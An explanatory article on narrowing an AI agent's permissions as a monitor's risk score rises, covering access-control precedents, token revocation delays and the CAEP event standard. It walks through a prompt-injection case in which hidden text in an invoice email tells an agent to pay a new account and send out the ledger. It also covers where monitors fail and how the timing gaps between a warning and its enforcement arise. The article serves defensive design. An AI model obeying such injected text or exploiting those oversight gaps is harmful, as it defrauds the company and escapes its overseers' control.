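# Using monitor outputs as live risk signals to narrow an AI agent's access during a task

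## What does it mean for a monitor to shrink an agent's access?

Monitor-driven narrowing is a security technique for AI agents, systems in which an AI model carries out multi-step tasks by operating other software. A monitor watches the agent and scores how suspicious its behaviour is. When the score rises, an authorization system removes some of the agent's permissions while the task continues. The technique combines access control, which governs who may do what to which resource, with the newer practice of watching AI models for signs of manipulation or misconduct.

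### Agents, credentials and access checks

An agent acts through tool calls, each a request to an outside system, such as a request to read a file or send a payment. The model writes the request in a set format, ordinary software executes it, and the model reads the result as text before choosing its next step. A separate component can refuse the request before it is executed. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) build their account of agent security on this point in the process in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources. They treat whatever the model writes as a proposal that something outside the model has to authorize.

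The agent also needs credentials to act. One definition of a credential from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is "evidence attesting to one's right to credit or authority". For software, this is usually a key or token sent with each request. Many of these keys and tokens work for whoever holds them. Surapani and colleagues point out that a bank's server cannot determine from a valid key of this kind whether the agent is doing its job or following a stranger's instruction.

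The standard precaution is least privilege, which means restricting a user or program "to the minimum necessary to accomplish assigned tasks", as NIST's *least privilege* entry puts it. Nobody knows exactly what an agent's minimum is in advance, because the agent picks its steps as it goes. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask industry how to apply least privilege in that situation, and whether authorization policies can change when an agent's context changes.

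In access control, a policy decision point decides whether to allow a request, and a policy enforcement point in front of the resource lets the request through or stops it. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020) compares the pair to an airport security checkpoint. Passengers clear the checkpoint once, and everyone in the boarding area then counts as trusted. Zero trust, the design the paper describes, makes that trusted area as small as possible and keeps re-examining whoever is in it. A monitor is separate from both components. It sends the decision point a risk signal, meaning its score in whatever form the authorization system receives it, and the decision point weighs that signal against its other rules.

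### The accounts-payable agent

Suppose a company has an agent work through 40 supplier emails and pay the invoices in them. The agent may read the mailbox and the ledger, draft payments, submit payments of up to 10,000 dollars, and send mail outside the company. These permissions are its granted authority, the most it is allowed to do during the task. Email 20 looks like an ordinary invoice, but hidden text at the bottom tells any AI assistant to pay 9,400 dollars into a new bank account and send a copy of the ledger to an outside address. When the agent reads this email, the monitor's score, which had stayed near 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, jumps to 0.7.

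No money has moved yet. The agent is also allowed to do everything the hidden text calls for, since the payment is below the limit and the agent may write to outsiders.

The attack is a prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in material the agent reads are meant to redirect it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, traces the weakness to how language models work. A model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text and predicts what comes next, with no built-in boundary between the two. David C concludes that developers may never fully fix the weakness.

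OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces a real attack from 2025. An email disguised as a follow-up on restructuring papers said that the recipient's assistant had full authorization to fetch employee data and submit it to an outside address. In testing, the attack worked half the time when a user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails.

Newer models resist attacks much better. The Decoder reported that attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 per cent of the time against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, down from 5.5 per cent for Opus 4.8. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05 per cent of direct attacks typed into a chat, but did worse when attacks arrived through tools and outside content, as email 20 does. An attacker can also send many emails. Surapani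 and colleagues consider a residual failure rate of a few per cent tolerable for text quality but not for irreversible actions.

### Four responses to suspicion

When the score jumps, the system can block a call, narrow the agent's access, ask a human or end the task. A design may combine these responses.

Blocking stops a single request and leaves all of the agent's permissions in place. When the agent tries to submit the 9,400 dollars, the enforcement point refuses only that request. *RATION* (2026), a design for risk-based access control, enforces firm rules this way. A component intercepts each proposed call, blocks any that breaks a rule, and tells the agent which rule the call broke.

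Narrowing changes what the agent may do from now on. The decision point removes the permissions to submit payments and send outside mail, but the agent can still read and draft. These remaining permissions are its effective authority, the part of its granted authority that it may use at this moment. The agent continues through emails 21 to 40 and prepares drafts for a person to release later. If it obeys the hidden text, it can draft a payment to the wrong account but can't submit it.

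Asking a human pauses a call until someone approves it. OpenAI uses a version of this in ChatGPT. When the assistant is about to send something from the conversation to a third party, the system either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer and tells the agent to find another way. Surapani and colleagues warn that people who see too many confirmations start to approve them mechanically.

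Ending the task stops the agent and revokes its credentials, withdrawing them entirely before they would have expired. The agent can then no longer act on the hidden instruction, but it also can't handle the emails from the 20 suppliers it has not reached.

### How narrowing differs from a filter and from fixed permissions

A filter that checks each call separately has no reason to block the agent from opening email 20, because reading mail is the agent's job. The calls that follow may each look proper too. Narrowing reduces the agent's access when it reads the email, before it makes any harmful request. This requires memory across calls.

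*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) makes the difference exact with a formal model. The monitor in this model has a decision rule and a state, and it also does the decision point's job. The rule decides each request, and an update function changes the state after the agent's steps, for instance by revoking a tool once the agent has read something untrusted. Later requests for that tool then fail, even if they look harmless. The drawback is that the agent can no longer pay suppliers 21 to 40 either, though nobody has found anything wrong with their invoices.

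A falling level of trust can produce this effect without anyone editing a rule. *SoK* (2025), a review of trust and authorization in agents, gives each action a risk score, higher for writing than for reading and higher for secrets than for public data. The system grants an action only if

risk of the action < current trust in the system.

Suppose drafting a payment has a risk of 0.3 and submitting one has a risk of 0.8. At a trust level of 0.9, the agent may do both. If the alarm over email 20 lowers trust to 0.5, the agent can still draft payments but can no longer submit them.

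Some systems respond to an agent's behaviour by loosening its limits. When an agent passes one of the softer activity thresholds in *RATION*, the monitor holds the call, prompts the agent to reconsider, and then raises the threshold to 1.5 times its previous value so that it doesn't keep interrupting at the same level of activity. After three interventions, the threshold is about 3.4 times its original value, so the agent has more room to act than it did before the warnings.

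Permissions fixed at the start have a different fault. They reflect what the company knew before the agent opened the first email. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes the usual trade-off, in which broad permissions give the agent authority the task does not need and narrow ones lead to more approval requests. The paper proposes starting the agent with little authority and letting it lease more as the work requires, within bounds the owner sets. Monitor-based narrowing instead reduces the agent's authority in response to suspicion.

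Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, comes closest to the arrangement in the accounts-payable example. The person or organization behind the agent sets a limit on its authority, and the agent's effective authority can shrink and recover but never exceed that limit. Shajari's example is a trading agent that a firm has approved for calm markets. When a severe disruption occurs, the agent goes from trading on its own to taking smaller positions, needing human approval or only making recommendations, even though its model and credentials have not changed. An agent's authority can therefore shrink without any misconduct. Shajari tested the mechanism with a simulated broker. The test shows that the software can reduce and restore authority as designed, but not that doing so prevents harm.

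### The feedback loop

The system narrows an agent's access in a repeating loop. The monitor observes what the agent reads and which calls it proposes, or in some cases what goes on inside the model, and turns the observation into a score. The decision point combines that score with the company's rules to set the agent's effective authority. The enforcement points in front of the payment system and the mail server apply the new limits to the next request. After the agent takes another step, the system reassesses. Rose and colleagues describe a similar cycle for ordinary networks, in which the decision side can revoke an approval it has already given and have the enforcement point shut the connection.

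Reassessment can also restore permissions, but a low score after a restriction can be misleading. Suppose the score falls back to 0.1 by email 25. The hidden text may still be in the agent's working memory, and the agent can no longer submit a payment, so the lack of suspicious payments is poor evidence that the danger has passed. A person who has read email 20 and checked the drafts has a much better reason to restore access.

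### Measuring the monitor

A threshold is the score at which the system acts. With a threshold of 0.5, the system doesn't narrow the agent's access until email 20. A system may have several thresholds, each with its own response.

At a given threshold, the detection rate is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise either rate but never reduce it.

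A monitor's false alarm rate depends on whether it is measured per tool call or per task. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless tool calls, and an agent's task involves one call for each of 40 harmless emails. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm during the task is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33 per cent.

AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a monitor scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC describes the ranking across all thresholds, so it doesn't show how many alarms are false at the threshold a company uses.

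### The case for and against

The argument for narrowing an agent's access is mostly that it reduces the harm done by a monitor's mistakes. *Kairos* (2026) describes a security design that holds an agent's actions in a staging area before releasing them. It starts from the observation that a monitor that can only allow or block must err towards either refusing legitimate work or releasing attacks. Narrowing does not remove this trade-off, but it makes a false alarm less disruptive. If email 20 turns out to be harmless, the company has 20 drafts awaiting release, whereas ending the task would have left 20 emails unread. Because a false alarm does less harm, it is justifiable to act on weaker evidence, and therefore earlier.

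The argument against this is that a risk score is a poor basis for security. OpenAI reports that filters that classify incoming text as malicious or harmless usually miss fully developed attacks, because the task amounts to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. David C would put the effort into safeguards that contain no language model and limit what the system can do. Surapani and colleagues accept risk scores for deciding when an otherwise permitted action needs extra approval, but reject them as a replacement for fixed rules on non-negotiable matters. The 10,000-dollar limit is such a rule and applies whatever the monitor outputs.

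A system can also narrow access without a score. David C relays a simple rule from an online discussion, under which a model that processes information from some party drops to that party's privileges. The accounts-payable agent would lose its power to pay at email 1, because every supplier is an outsider. That defeats the hidden instruction, but the agent can then never pay an invoice by itself. A monitor is useful to the extent that it lets the agent keep its authority through the 39 harmless emails and removes it at the twentieth. If the score stays low at that email, the agent still holds every permission the attacker needs.

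## Where has access already been tied to live risk?

Computer security has precedents for risk-dependent access that long predate AI agents. They come from operating systems, military information sharing, digital media and corporate networks, and they differ in what they measure and how they respond.

### Slowing down a suspicious program

By 2000, intrusion detectors could kill programs and cut network connections, but administrators rarely let them, because a wrong response could throw a legitimate user off the network. In *Automated Response Using System-Call Delays*, Somayaji and Forrest (2000) argued that false alarms would never disappear, since legitimate users and programs keep doing new things. They proposed making each response so small that a mistaken one would do little harm.

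Their system, pH (short for process homeostasis), was an extension to the core of the Linux operating system. A running program, or process, has to ask the operating system for nearly everything it does, such as opening a file. Each of these requests is a system call. For every program, pH learns which calls normally come shortly before which others, within a window of six calls. It treats a call as anomalous if the call forms a pair with an earlier one that the program's normal profile does not contain. It then counts the anomalies among the process's last 128 calls and delays each further call by

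delay = delay factor × 2^(number of recent anomalies).

The tests used a delay factor of 4, measured in hundredths of a second. One recent anomaly delays each call by 0.08 seconds, which few users would notice. Four anomalies delay each call by 0.64 seconds, and twelve by nearly three minutes. The delay falls as the anomalies drop out of the 128-call record.

A delayed process keeps all its permissions, but pH has a separate response that comes closer to narrowing access. Once a process's anomaly count has exceeded a set limit, pH blocks every attempt by that process to switch to a different program. Otherwise, an intruder who had hijacked one program could switch to another and start again with a clean profile. The block depends on the highest count the process has ever reached, so it remains after behaviour returns to normal.

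Somayaji and Forrest tried both responses against three attacks, each of which could give an intruder full control of the computer.

| Attack | Anomalies | Delays alone | Ban on switching programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret password built into a remote-login program | 5 | Intruder got in, on a much slower connection | Stopped the attack |
| Memory overflow in the same program | 4 | Intruder got a command shell, slowed by 0.64 seconds per call | Stopped the attack |
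| Operating-system flaw exploited through a mail server | 47 in one process | Stopped the attack in effect, with delays of at least two hours | No effect |

Neither response stopped all three attacks. The ban failed against the mail-server attack because that attack didn't need the permission the ban removed. It planted a privileged shell in a temporary folder, so the mail server never had to launch the intruder's shell itself.

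Monitoring every process made a large software build take about 4 per cent longer and a search of the file system almost 10 per cent longer. False alarms were a bigger nuisance. On the researchers' own computers, pH slowed desktop clocks and battery monitors when someone moved a window. Even a small delay to the program that controls the display could freeze the user's whole session, because everything on the screen depended on it.

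### Weighing risk against need

Robert McGraw of the US National Security Agency wanted live risk to widen access as well as narrow it. *Risk-Adaptable Access Control (RAdAC)* (2009) argued that military computer systems were too rigid about sharing information. A commander in the field can decide to show classified material to someone without the right clearance when the operation depends on it. A computer that only compares clearances with classifications cannot make that exception, even when withholding the information would do more damage than sharing it.

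Risk-adaptive access control, as the idea is now usually called, weighs security risk against operational need, meaning how far the success of an operation depends on sharing the information. McGraw's version has seven steps:

1. The system estimates the risk of granting the request, based on the person, the equipment and the surroundings, and combines these into an overall figure.
2. It compares the estimates with the risk that the policy accepts for the information in question.
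3. If the risk is acceptable, the policy determines whether the person must also show a need. If not, the system grants access.
4. If the risk is too high, the policy determines whether need may override it, for which kinds of risk and in what circumstances. If need may not override it, the system refuses access.
5. Where need counts, the system assesses it from facts such as the person's rank, location or membership of a group. It may also ask another person or an automated service to vouch for the need.
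6. It compares the need with the level the policy requires, and grants or refuses access.
7. It records the decision and the reasons for it, and uses them to improve later decisions.

McGraw's slides, *Risk Adaptable Access Control (RAdAC)* (2009), add two risk limits. A critical need can justify access when the risk is between the normal and maximum limits, but not when it is above the maximum. The paper is less strict and accepts that information may sometimes have to be shared whatever the risk, such as when troops are under heavy fire.

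If the company with the accounts-payable agent sets its limits at 0.5 and 0.8, the score of 0.7 after email 20 falls between them, so the company could still release an urgent payment, such as one to keep a factory's electricity on. The evidence of urgency would have to come from a person or the company's own records, because hidden text in an email can include a claim of urgency as easily as a bank account number.

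McGraw did not expect a full version before 2016 and listed many obstacles:

- The system would need data on people who had never been through a security clearance. McGraw's paper wonders whether a miniature background check could be done online.
- Someone would have to find a way to calculate risk consistently, and prove that the machinery worked correctly.
- Software would have to translate policymakers' intentions into machine-readable rules and resolve contradictions between them.
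- Nearly every decision would have to be instantaneous.
- Officials would object that giving classified information to people without clearance is illegal.

The last challenge on McGraw's slides is revoking access. The seven steps begin with a request and end with a decision, so they do not cover risk that rises after the system grants access.

### Withdrawing access during use

An earlier model had already dealt with that case. Park and Sandhu (2004), in *The UCONABC Usage Control Model*, observed that access control traditionally checks a user before access begins and then lets the access continue unchecked. This suits a quick file request better than a music subscription or an e-book that customers pay for by the minute. Their model, usage control, adds authorization checks that continue during use. For a subject *s* with a right *r* to an object *o*, the basic rule is

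stopped(*s*, *o*, *r*) ⇐ not onA(attributes of *s*, attributes of *o*, *r*).

Here onA is the ongoing authorization, a condition that must stay true while access lasts. If it becomes false, the system withdraws access. In one example, at most ten people may use a document at once. When an eleventh arrives, the system lets them in and cuts off whoever has been idle longest.

Usage control also allows the attributes to change as a result of access. A customer's prepaid credit, for example, falls with each use, without any action by an administrator. The accounts-payable agent fits this pattern. Its risk score is an attribute, and reading email 20 raises it. The company could write the rule

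stopped(agent, payment system, submit) ⇐ risk score ≥ 0.5.

The agent then loses the right to submit payments because of what happened when it used its right to read mail. *Formal Model and Policy Specification of Usage Control*, by Zhang, Parisi-Presicce and colleagues, builds this kind of dependence into a mathematical version of the model. It tracks each combination of subject, object and right separately as it moves between six states: initial, requesting, denied, accessing, revoked and ended. In these terms, narrowing an agent's access means moving some of its combinations to "revoked" and leaving the others unchanged.

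The models leave practical problems open. Park and Sandhu described ongoing authorization as rarely implemented and left the timing of the checks to whoever builds the system. Zhang and colleagues assume that every action takes effect instantly, but note that a real update may be late or fail. Some software now supports ongoing checks, including the open-source authorization library Casbin. Unlike reading an e-book, an agent's payment request may finish too quickly to interrupt, so the ongoing check has to cover the agent's right to make further requests during the task.

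*An Attribute Based Framework for Risk-Adaptive Access Control Models* (Kandala, Sandhu and Bhamidipati, 2011) combines usage control with McGraw's model so that the system keeps re-evaluating risk while access lasts. Usage control lacked a calculation of risk and an explicit record of past decisions, while McGraw's model lacked continuing checks and attributes that change through use.

One of the model's sample policies lets a person read a classified document only if the estimated risk is below a limit, the person's clearance is high enough and two military alert levels are within set ranges. A low risk score therefore can't make up for insufficient clearance, though the model lets an approved authority override a decision under specified conditions.

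The combined model also records who supplied each attribute and how much assurance the supplier gives. A company could use this to treat a score from a well-tested monitor differently from a score from an experimental one. Kandala and colleagues did not propose a way to calculate risk, and they left open how to be sure that a given risk function would perform as expected. They mentioned that users could include "intelligent autonomous agents" but limited the model to humans for simplicity.

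### Scoring requests under zero trust

The zero trust architecture of Rose and colleagues splits the policy decision point into two parts. A policy engine decides whether to grant, refuse or revoke access and logs the decision. A policy administrator carries it out by signaling the enforcement points to open or shut a connection, and generates any credentials needed for the session. These components communicate over a channel logically separate from the one carrying ordinary work. An agent in such a network could request access but could not directly reach the component that sets its permissions.

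The policy engine reaches its decision through a trust algorithm, which can draw on:

- the request itself and the software making it
- the subject's identity, privileges and, in some versions, past behaviour
- the condition of the device, such as whether its software is up to date
- the requirements for using the resource
- intelligence about current threats.

Official US guidance has described a form of score-based narrowing since 2020. A score-based algorithm gives each source of information a weight, calculates a confidence level and compares it with a threshold. If the score is too low, the system can refuse the request or reduce the subject's privileges, for example by allowing it to read a file but not change it. A criteria-based algorithm instead grants access only if the request meets every condition set for the resource.

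Algorithms also differ in whether they consider history. A singular algorithm judges each request separately, which is faster but can miss an attacker who stays within a user's permitted role. A contextual algorithm also considers recent activity. Rose and colleagues give the example of a human resources employee who normally opens 20 to 30 staff records a day. A contextual algorithm can raise an alert if the number suddenly passes 100, even if the employee is allowed to open them all. Narrowing an agent's access because of an email it has read requires a contextual algorithm.

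Rose and colleagues prefer contextual algorithms where the infrastructure supports them. When combined with scores, these algorithms can adapt faster than rules that administrators have to edit. Rose and colleagues also warn that during initial tuning, a badly configured system refuses requests it should approve.

The policy administrator can shut an open connection, for instance after a security alert, or pause it until the user proves their identity again. NIST's *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (2023), a draft practical guide with example implementations, similarly describes a continuous risk assessment "to establish and maintain the access", which includes checking whether a user's behaviour is consistent. Event standards and commercial products now address the separate engineering problem of getting alerts to the administrator in time.

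### How a strong attribute can hide a weak one

*Zero Trust Score-based Network-level Access Control in Enterprise Networks* (Bradatsch, Miroshkin and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of scoring an access request. The simpler one adds points for every reassuring attribute of the user, the device and the communication channel, and grants access if the total exceeds the risk of the request. The other scores each of the three separately and requires every score to exceed the risk. Bradatsch and colleagues argue that a high score for the device should not offset an untrustworthy user, as it can in a single total.

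The same thing can happen with an agent. Suppose the company rates the accounts-payable agent from 0 to 1 on four points and requires an average above 0.6. Its credentials score 1.0, and its host computer and network connection score 0.9 each. After email 20, the monitor's suspicion of 0.7 leaves the agent with a conduct score of 0.3. The average is

(1.0 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3) / 4 = 0.775,

so the agent can still submit payments. Even a conduct score of 0 would give an average of 0.7. The monitor could be certain of an attack and still not change the outcome. If each score had to exceed 0.6 separately, the conduct score would block the payment by itself.

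Bradatsch and colleagues calculate their separate scores with subjective logic, a method for reasoning with incomplete evidence. It divides an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. The score is the belief plus a share of the uncertainty, half by default. In their example, a user, Alice, enters the correct password after five failed attempts. The system assigns a belief of 0.2, a disbelief of 0.6 and an uncertainty of 0.2, so her score is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.3. The risk of the request is only 0.1 because the server's software is up to date, and Alice passes the user check. Separate scores don't guarantee caution, because the result also depends on the threshold.

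Even with three separate scores, good evidence can still offset bad evidence within each score. In this design, the user score combines passwords with habits such as the usual rate of requests, so a valid credential could partly make up for strange behaviour. For an agent, it would be safer to keep evidence about conduct separate from evidence about identity.

The threshold in this design also changes with circumstances, such as whether the network is under attack. Recalculating it for every request added about 7 per cent to the decision time. With 64 streams of requests running at once, a decision took about 126 milliseconds with a fixed threshold and 133 with a changing one when the attributes were already in memory. When the system had to fetch them from a database, the times rose to roughly 295 and 317 milliseconds. The scoring took only millionths of a second. These tests used dummy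 data and measured only speed. Bradatsch and colleagues left the question of whether separate scores lead to fewer wrong decisions for future work.

### What carries over to AI agents

Much of the design of these earlier systems can be reused for AI agents. A system can respond in degrees, recheck access during use, keep the access decision separate from its enforcement, and prevent good scores from cancelling out a bad one. But there is little evidence that this reduces harm. Of these precedents, only the system-call experiment tested a response against actual attacks, and it included only three attacks.

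The biggest difference is that most of the later designs rely heavily on identity. NIST's glossary entry for *Risk Adaptive (Adaptable) Access Control* gives three examples of what a system would use to determine risk: the strength of the authentication method, the assurance of the connection and the user's physical location. Measures like these help catch an impostor with a stolen password, but they don't help when hidden text redirects an agent. The agent still has the same credentials, computer and connection, and it would pass if asked to authenticate again.

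In this respect, pH is a better model for monitoring agents than the newer systems. A hijacked login program also keeps its identity and privileges, and pH detected the attacks from what the program did. An agent's monitor has to examine what the agent does or what it has read.

A daily count of staff records can expose an employee who copies files over several hours, but the accounts-payable agent could submit the fraudulent payment in the next call after reading email 20. The monitor's score therefore also has to reach the decision point before the enforcement point releases that call.

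Delays would also work differently against a fraudulent payment, which takes a single tool call. The attacks on pH involved many system calls, so the delays added up, and Somayaji and Forrest expected long ones to frustrate an intruder. An attacker who planted the payment instruction days earlier loses nothing if the money arrives a minute late. A delay is still useful if a person or a slower monitor uses the time to examine the payment, and Somayaji and Forrest noted that slowing a process leaves time for more sophisticated analysis.

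Normal behaviour is also harder to define for an agent. pH worked best on programs with narrow, repetitive jobs. The login and mail programs usually settled into a stable profile within a day or two. Large programs such as the Netscape browser and the Emacs text editor tended never to settle, so pH never delayed them. In the memory-overflow attack, the intruder's command shell inherited a delay from the hijacked program and kept it indefinitely, because pH had no stable profile for the shell and so had no basis for increasing or lifting the delay.

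A general-purpose agent is more like the browser than the mail program because its tasks vary. It may summarize a contract and then repair a website, and a sequence of calls that is normal for one task may be alarming in the other. An agent that only pays invoices is easier to profile, but its work also changes when the company takes on a new supplier.

Kandala and colleagues include the purpose of a request among the attributes that determine access. A monitor could likewise compare each of the agent's actions with its assigned task, as well as with what it did last month. This comparison could expose sending the ledger to an outside address, which has nothing to do with paying invoices. The $9,400 payment is harder to catch because it looks like the assigned work. To detect the fraud, the monitor would need information showing that the bank account was new or that the instruction to pay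 came from hidden text.

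## Can a warning reach the access check in time?

A monitor may raise the accounts-payable agent's score within a second of the agent reading email 20, but the fraudulent payment can still go through if the change in access reaches the payment system too late. The last step, sending that change from the policy decision point to the payment system, is often the slowest because of how software credentials work.

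### Why a token stays valid after a warning

Software usually gets into an online service by presenting an access token. An identity service, called the issuer, verifies who is asking and signs a token that lists the holder, the service it is for and when it expires. The service that receives the token, called the resource, can check the signature and expiry time without contacting the issuer, so the check is fast and the resource keeps working when the issuer is down.

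The drawback is that the token reflects the information the issuer had when it signed. If the monitor raises an alarm a minute later, the resource still accepts the request because the signature is valid and the token has not expired. Microsoft describes this gap in its documentation for Azure DevOps, a service for software teams. Azure DevOps tokens generally last an hour, so when an administrator deletes a user's account, the service may take up to an hour to respond because it waits for the existing token to expire.

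### Counting the calls

The time between a suspicious event and its effect on access has three parts:

total delay = detection time + delivery time + remaining validity.

Detection time is how long the monitor takes to produce a score. Delivery time is how long the resulting signal takes to reach a component that can act on it. Remaining validity is how long the resource then keeps accepting the old credential. If the signal makes the resource stop accepting the credential at once, remaining validity is zero.

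Suppose the agent makes one call every two seconds and detection is immediate. If the signal goes only to the issuer, a token with an hour left allows 3,600 / 2 = 1,800 more calls. If an event reaches the resource in ten seconds and cancels the token there, the agent can make 5 more calls.

Even a five-call delay may be too long. Suppose the agent handles each email in four calls, which read the message, look up the supplier in the ledger, draft the payment and submit it. The agent then submits the payment six seconds after reading email 20, so a warning that takes ten seconds arrives too late to stop it. That warning would still prevent most of what the agent might do next, because about 80 calls remain after email 20. Those calls take less than three minutes, so a warning that takes five minutes would arrive after the task is over.

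A fast channel also can't make up for a slow monitor. *Behavioral Anomaly Detection for Agents*, a set of notes on monitoring methods, reports that Salesforce's monitoring system for its Agentforce agents reduced about 1.8 million prompts a day to fewer than 30 alerts worth acting on. But the system worked in batches and took 12 to 24 hours to detect a problem. In 12 hours, an agent making a call every two seconds makes 21,600 calls. A monitor like this can inform which permissions an agent gets the next day, but it can't narrow access during a five-minute task. Salesforce aims to score activity as it happens.

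Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* describes a much faster detector, which generates a finding in near-real time when it detects a potential attack on an agent, such as a malicious script. This shortens only the detection time, since another component still has to act on the finding.

### Four ways to shorten the delay

If an agent makes one call every two seconds, shortening token lifetimes from an hour to five minutes cuts the most calls it can make after a warning from 1,800 to 150. The average is about 75, since a warning is equally likely at any point in a token's life. But the issuer has to handle twelve times as many renewals. Limiting the agent to one call after a warning would require two-second tokens, so it would have to contact the issuer for practically every call. Short lifetimes help only if the issuer receives the risk signal and refuses the next token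 or issues a narrower one.

Before serving each request, the resource can check with the issuer that the token is still valid, which is called introspection. A revoked token then stops working at the next call, but every call needs an extra network exchange, and the resource stops working if the issuer does. Caching the answers for a minute reduces the traffic, but the resource may then accept a revoked token for up to a minute.

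Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) contrasts introspection with a revocation request, in which a client requests that the issuer cancel a token. A revocation request is a poor safeguard when the client itself is under suspicion. Cancelling the token at the issuer also has no effect on a resource that never checks the token's status with the issuer.

With **pushed events**, the issuer or a risk service can notify the resource when something changes. The resource doesn't have to check before each call, but calls that arrive before the notification still go through. Every resource also has to support the same kind of notification.

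An **inline gateway** can hold each of the agent's calls until the monitor has judged it. This can stop the judged call itself, which the other methods cannot do unless the warning arrives first. The agent has to wait during detection instead of continuing to act. A monitor that needs one second per call would lengthen the 160-call invoice task from 320 seconds to 480. The gateway could avoid most of that delay by holding only payments and outgoing mail. The monitor can score email 20 while the agent looks up the supplier and drafts the payment, so it has six seconds before it delays the task.

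| Method | Further calls once the monitor has a score |
|---|---|
| Token with an hour left, no other check | 1,800 |
| Five-minute token | Up to 150 |
| Query with answers saved for a minute | Up to 30 |
| Event delivered in ten seconds | 5 |
| Gateway that holds each call for a score | 0 |

A gateway protects only the traffic that passes through it. If the agent can run code and holds a token that the payment system accepts, it can call the payment system directly. The gateway should therefore hold the token and attach it only to calls it has approved. Microsoft notes a similar limit in its identity service, whose access policies cannot evaluate calls that never reach it.

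The gateway can also stand between the agent and its model. MuleSoft, which makes software for connecting business systems, documents a design in which a person reviews a flagged agent and can quarantine it, blocking its access to the model through the protected gateways. An agent that depends on those gateways then can't choose its next step, whatever access tokens it holds. Quarantine ends the task instead of narrowing the agent's access, and waiting for a reviewer adds delay.

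### Shared Signals and CAEP

Products from different companies can exchange pushed events only if sender and receiver use the same format. The OpenID Foundation, an industry standards body, publishes two specifications for this. The Shared Signals Framework covers how a transmitter sends signed security messages to a receiver, and the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines what the messages contain. The final version of CAEP, *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, August 2025), describes its purpose as letting receivers reduce the access of "human or robotic users", among others.

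For the accounts-payable agent, the company's risk service would be the transmitter and the payment system the receiver. The payment system sets up a stream and chooses how to receive events. With push delivery, the risk service sends each event when it occurs, while with polling, the payment system collects waiting events. *CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Deshpande and Schreiber, 2026) makes polling the default if the receiver doesn't choose. Polling once a minute can delay delivery by as much as 60 seconds, or 30 of the agent's calls, unless the risk service holds the request open until it has an event to send.

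The receiver checks the signature on each event, so an outsider can't forge an all-clear. A lack of events could mean that nothing has happened or that the connection has failed. The receiver can ask for a test event to find out which.

CAEP defines eight types of event. The "session-revoked" event announces that a session has ended. The "token-claims-change" event supplies new values for statements inside a token, such as the holder's role, and comes closest to narrowing. The company could use it to tell the payment system that the agent's role has changed from one that submits payments to one that only drafts them. The "risk-level-change" event reports a new level of risk and leaves the response to the receiver. It has these fields:

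| Field | Status | Content |
|---|---|---|
| `principal` | Required | The kind of entity at risk, such as USER, DEVICE, SESSION or GROUP |
| `current_level` | Required | LOW, MEDIUM or HIGH |
| `risk_reason` | Recommended | A short text giving the reason |
| `previous_level` | Optional | LOW, MEDIUM or HIGH |
| `event_timestamp` | Optional | When the level changed |

The message containing these fields identifies the sender, the intended receiver and the particular user, device or session. AI agents are not among the named kinds of entity, but the field also accepts other kinds that the framework defines. The company could report the agent's current session as the entity at risk, so that the alarm over email 20 doesn't affect the agent's other tasks.

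### What a three-level signal leaves out

The event has no field for a numerical score. Suppose the risk service reports scores below 0.4 as LOW, scores from 0.4 to 0.8 as MEDIUM, and higher scores as HIGH. The score of 0.7 after email 20 would reach the payment system as MEDIUM.

If the payment system has a rule against submitting payments at a risk score of 0.5 or above, it can no longer apply that rule, because 0.45 and 0.7 are both reported as MEDIUM. It can stop payments at MEDIUM and cause more false alarms, or wait for HIGH and let this payment through. The risk service also doesn't report changes within a level, such as a rise from 0.45 to 0.79.

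The event also has no fields to record which monitor produced the score, how often that monitor is wrong, which tool call or email caused the alarm, or how long the warning should last. The risk service could put some of this in the reason field, but the payment system could act on it automatically only if both sides had agreed on the wording beforehand.

Coarse levels do make it easier to replace the monitor. If the new monitor's scores run on a different scale, the company can adjust the conversion in one place and leave every receiver as it is. Three levels may also be enough for a receiver that has only three responses. A company that wants finer control can keep the raw score inside its own decision point and send other services the resulting permissions, using "token-claims-change", which suits that purpose better than a risk level.

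Products may not support either event, however. In the July 2026 draft of the interoperability profile, Tulshibagwale and colleagues require compatible products to support at least one of three uses: revoking sessions, reporting changed credentials and reporting whether a device complies with security policy. Neither "risk-level-change" nor "token-claims-change" is among them, so two products can conform to the profile and still have no shared way to pass on a raised risk level. Revoking the session is the obvious fit for an agent under suspicion, but it removes all of the session's access. Anyone who wants to narrow access across different vendors' products has to confirm separately that both sides support the necessary event.

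### Microsoft's version for human users

Microsoft uses pushed events in Entra, the identity service that issues tokens for Microsoft 365 and many other applications. Entra's continuous access evaluation, based on CAEP, became generally available in January 2022, according to Insinuator.

According to Microsoft, services such as Exchange and Teams subscribe to critical events, including an elevated risk rating for a user. After receiving an event, the service responds to the client's next request with an instruction to get a new token, which Entra can then refuse to issue. The client's software must be able to handle this instruction, so an agent's software would need to as well.

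The goal is a response in near real time, but Microsoft warns that events may take up to 15 minutes to spread. In that time, an agent that makes one call every two seconds can make 450 calls, almost three times as many as the whole invoice task needs.

Support for continuous access evaluation also varies by service. Microsoft lists Dataverse, a data storage service, as the only part of its Power Platform that supports it.

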